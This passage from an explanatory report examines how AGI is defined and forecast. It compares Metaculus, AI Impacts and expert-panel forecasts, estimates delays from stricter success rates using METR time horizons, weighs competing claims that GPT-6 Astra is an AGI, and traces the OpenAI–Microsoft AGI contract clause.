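The same trial could show whether the border between two levels marks a real change. If errors drop suddenly at a certain score, perhaps because systems above it start to detect their own mistakes, that would be a much better reason to put the border there than the fact that 90 is a round number. If errors instead fall steadily as scores rise, the border is only a convenient place to divide the scale.

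### Is AGI one thing that anyone can measure?

A more basic objection is that no test could validate a level of AGI because the term has no single meaning, and almost any result can count as progress towards a goal this vague. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in AI research, including doing a wide variety of tasks, being trainable for any task, and coping with data not seen in training. One system may be more general in the first sense and another in the second. They also argue that "intelligence" involves a value judgement about which abilities are desirable, so experts can't settle its meaning by collecting more data.

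A score can be useful without measuring one thing. Doctors give newborn babies an Apgar score, which adds up marks for five signs, including heart rate, breathing and muscle tone. Desai and colleagues mention it as an example of a score whose parts need not correlate. It is useful if it helps doctors recognise babies who need attention. A level of AGI could likewise summarise several separate abilities without a general factor behind them, but its usefulness would then depend heavily on whether it predicted anything.

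Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a related reply, that researchers should define AGI better instead of giving it up. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating some of the disagreements, and accept that such work might reduce the problems they describe. But they think that even a careful definition would not stop people from using a word as loaded as "AGI" to exaggerate what AI can do. They would prefer researchers to pursue many specific goals, chosen with the people the technology affects.

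These positions can be reconciled. A rough common scale is useful for seeing whether AI is improving faster than before, and the ECI provides one without labelling any point on it "AGI". A hospital that wants an AI system to read scans still needs to test it on reading scans, whatever the system's overall level. The objection is strongest against labelling one point on the scale "AGI" and basing laws, contracts and research plans on that label.

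## How far do these choices move forecasts and claims that AGI has arrived?

Published forecasts of AGI run from 2028 to 2050, but they do not all predict the same event. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts.

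| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (July 2026) | one system passes four tests, all on a screen | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system (July 2026) | one system passes four harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts (2023 survey) | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
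| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (spring 2026) | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### What does each forecast require?

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets four tests for weakly general AI. A single system must pass as human in a text conversation and score at least 90 percent on sentences whose meaning depends on common sense. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

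The first general AI system has to pass as human for two hours while judges try to expose it using text, images and sound. It also has to assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects, and solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

These criteria settle many of the choices that Morris and colleagues left open. They name the tasks, and they combine two aggregation rules for the exam questions by requiring at least 75 percent in every subject and an average of 90 percent. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the second Metaculus question on the forecasting site Manifold, includes the condition that "at least some humans" can meet every requirement.

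But exact criteria can exclude systems for reasons that have little to do with general intelligence. The model Ferrari task requires robotics, whereas Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as a bonus. A system that could do every office job in 2029 but couldn't handle small plastic parts would not count, so the October 2032 forecast is partly about robots. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Leading models are trained on so much online text that it probably includes more than that, so they could fail this condition however good they are at mathematics.

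This may help explain why the date for weakly general AI has moved later while AI has improved. At the end of August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was April 2027, with a 50 percent chance that the date would fall between January 2026 and June 2030. Two months later, the median for Anthony's question was October 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. Some forecasters may now doubt that anyone will run these exact tests, rather than doubt that AI has the abilities. The date for the first general AI system has barely moved in recent months. It was September 2032 in March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in July.

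The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the institute's median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore roughly half of that, or 40 percent, and the median without that assumption would be later. The Metaculus medians already include the possibility that AGI comes very late or never. The institute's experts are also predicting when they will agree, so if they remain as divided as researchers are now, the date could be later even if the technology arrives when they expect.

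### Is it the definition or the forecasters?

Metaculus's forecast of 2028 and the institute's forecast of 2050 use different definitions and come from different forecasters, so the table cannot show how much of the 22-year gap is due to each. Some narrower comparisons can help.

Forecasters using the same definition give modestly different dates. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Manifold uses Metaculus's criteria for the first general AI system but gives an expected year of about 2036, four years later than Metaculus. Part of that gap may arise because Manifold reports an average and Metaculus a median, and a few very late predictions can raise an average well above the median. The two figures may also come from different months.

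Metaculus's two questions are a better guide to the effect of the definition, because many of the same people probably answer both. The forecast dates are a little over four years apart.

AI Impacts found a much larger gap within a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports forecasts that 2,778 researchers made in 2023. Some predicted when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others predicted when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116.

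The 69-year gap between the forecasts for machine intelligence and full automation may arise because the word "occupation" makes people think of a surgeon or a teacher, and of everything that could go wrong. A stricter definition can't explain the gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than machine intelligence. Laws and slow adoption don't explain it either, because the survey's instructions limited both groups to considering what would be feasible.

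An exact definition would therefore stop forecasters from predicting different events, but it would not make their answers consistent. Anyone surveying forecasters about a framework's levels should describe the same level in two ways, give each description to a random half of the panel, and publish both forecast dates. Readers should give little weight to either date if the two are decades apart.

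### How many months is a higher success rate worth?

Some of a framework's choices can be expressed as differences in time, because METR has measured how quickly AI improves. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is at least 16 hours at a 50 percent success rate but only 3.1 hours at 80 percent. One forecaster might be satisfied when AI succeeds at half of all 16-hour tasks, while a stricter one might want it to succeed at 80 percent.

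To satisfy the stricter forecaster, the 80 percent horizon has to grow from 3.1 hours to 16, or about 5.2-fold, which takes about 2.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, the extra wait is:

log₂(16 / 3.1) × 4 months ≈ 9.5 months

Requiring the higher success rate therefore delays the milestone by at least nine months. The delay could be longer, because 16 hours is only a lower limit on the length of task Mythos Preview can do half the time. If it can do longer tasks at that rate, AI met the less strict forecaster's standard before this model existed.

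The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate, that the 80 percent horizon grows as fast as the 50 percent one, and that both forecasters use METR's tasks. The result also depends on which AI model's horizons are used. Claude Opus 4.5's are further apart, at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent and 27 minutes for 80 percent, and the same calculation gives almost 14 months.

METR's curve can extend the estimate to higher success rates, though the results become less reliable. The last column uses the slower doubling time that METR estimated in 2025.

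| Required success rate on 16-hour tasks | Extra wait if horizons double every 4 months | Extra wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 months | 17 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 26 months |
| 99% | 31 months | 55 months |

The same method works for other choices that change the length of a task. If someone who knows the code can finish one of METR's week-long tasks in a day or two, comparing AI with that person instead of a newcomer moves the date by about five to nine months. OpenAI's records of its own research imply a horizon of about two hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Closing that 20-fold gap would take about 17 months if the horizon for OpenAI's research also doubled every four months, but nobody has shown that it does.

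These delays are short compared with the gaps between the forecasts. But the method works only for abilities that are already improving at a known rate. Nobody has a doubling time for assembling model cars or for remembering last week's conversation without notes, so making such an ability compulsory could delay AGI by a month or by 20 years. When two forecasts differ by decades, the choice of compulsory abilities is probably a likelier explanation than the success rate.

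### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a journalist asked him whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said that he personally thought so, according to an Israeli report, ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*.

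OpenAI has been more cautious. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that Sam Altman called AGI, at best, "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

Brockman made a more specific claim in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This prediction depends on how people define AGI as well as on what the models can do. Researchers could test it by asking a representative sample to write down their thresholds before the next release. Otherwise, people could raise or lower their thresholds after seeing what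 the model does.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared without qualification that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year, after one based on the popularity of AI agents. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, he had recently treated the term as effectively meaningless, and his post about Astra called for 400,000 more Nvidia chips to come online. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no definition of AGI to check the claim against.

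Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus as calling Huang's statement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus judged that Astra meets only one or two of the ten criteria on his own list, far short of the eight that he and Miles Brundage had agreed on. His verdict is easier to check than Huang's because the list is public, but it reflects the list's emphasis on prize-winning work.

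ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI, even though Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7 percent with another. One reason, according to Business Standard, is that the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. This objection concerns the test's construct validity, so a perfect score with either harness would not answer it.

The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter doesn't settle the question either. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. Only the first score is above half, so whether Astra can do "most" of the work depends on the test. Neither score shows that Astra outperforms people or what share of the economy the tasks represent.

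A week after the release, AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

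A framework should require one named system to meet all of a level's requirements. Otherwise, a company could claim AGI by combining the best results of several models, none of which is general. Brockman supported his claim by saying that "these models" were solving mathematical problems that had been open for a century. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. But AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra helped to formalize and verify it.

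Researchers were still divided two weeks after the release. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes views ranging from AGI having arrived years ago to current systems lacking something essential. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told him that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thought that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data and use far less computing power.

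| Who | Verdict | Choice the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | AGI arrived with early language models | whether attempting many tasks is enough, or a system must also do them well |
| Brockman | AGI is arriving about now | whose threshold counts, and whether written notes count as memory |
| Huang | AGI has arrived | none that he stated |
| Marcus | Astra falls short | the ten tasks and the requirement to pass eight |
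| ARC Prize | its test doesn't prove AGI | whether success in closed games shows ability elsewhere |
| Goertzel | something is missing | whether creativity is compulsory |
| Bach | something is missing | whether learning efficiency counts as well as the result |

Only part of this disagreement is about what Astra can do. On memory, for example, Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, and Brockman replied that whether a system stores memories in the model itself or on a scratchpad is a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests exclude tools like scratchpads. If Astra can retain new information only in its notes, it could score at most 90 out of 100, which is below their threshold for AGI.

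More testing would help judge Astra against Marcus's list and the charter, since both concern results. It would do little to persuade Bach, who could accept every score and still object to how much data and computing the system needed. Morris and colleagues take the opposite side by grading capabilities rather than processes, but Chollet's measure of learning efficiency is closer to Bach's view.

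### When AGI was a term in a contract

Until 2026, a declaration of AGI could have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, as its charter defines it, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. The board's six members could therefore have decided whether Microsoft's licences covered a system by interpreting the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work".

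The companies may have used a more measurable definition in private. Willison cites a December 2024 press report that an undisclosed agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Profits are easier to estimate than intelligence, but a narrow system that sold advertisements very well might qualify, while a general one might not if competitors kept prices low.

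In October 2025, the board lost sole control of the decision when OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say who would choose the panel or what evidence it would need. The following February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition and the process remained the same, but did not give the definition.

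Two months later, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published matching statements about an amended agreement, and neither statement mentions AGI.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | through 2032, including models developed after AGI | through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud | until AGI | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first |
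| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a fixed total |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing. Siegler reports that when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's *Our structure* still states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, but it doesn't specify who decides when AGI has arrived.

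The change made it much easier to announce AGI. Under the October agreement, OpenAI would have saved money if the panel had confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would have lost some of its rights, so both had reason to examine the evidence closely. By September 2026, neither company's payments depended on the answer. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use without any downside. The old clause required someone other than OpenAI to check the claim, though it may not have prevented exaggeration, since it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. For the payments, the two companies have since replaced that check with a date and a spending cap, citing "greater predictability".
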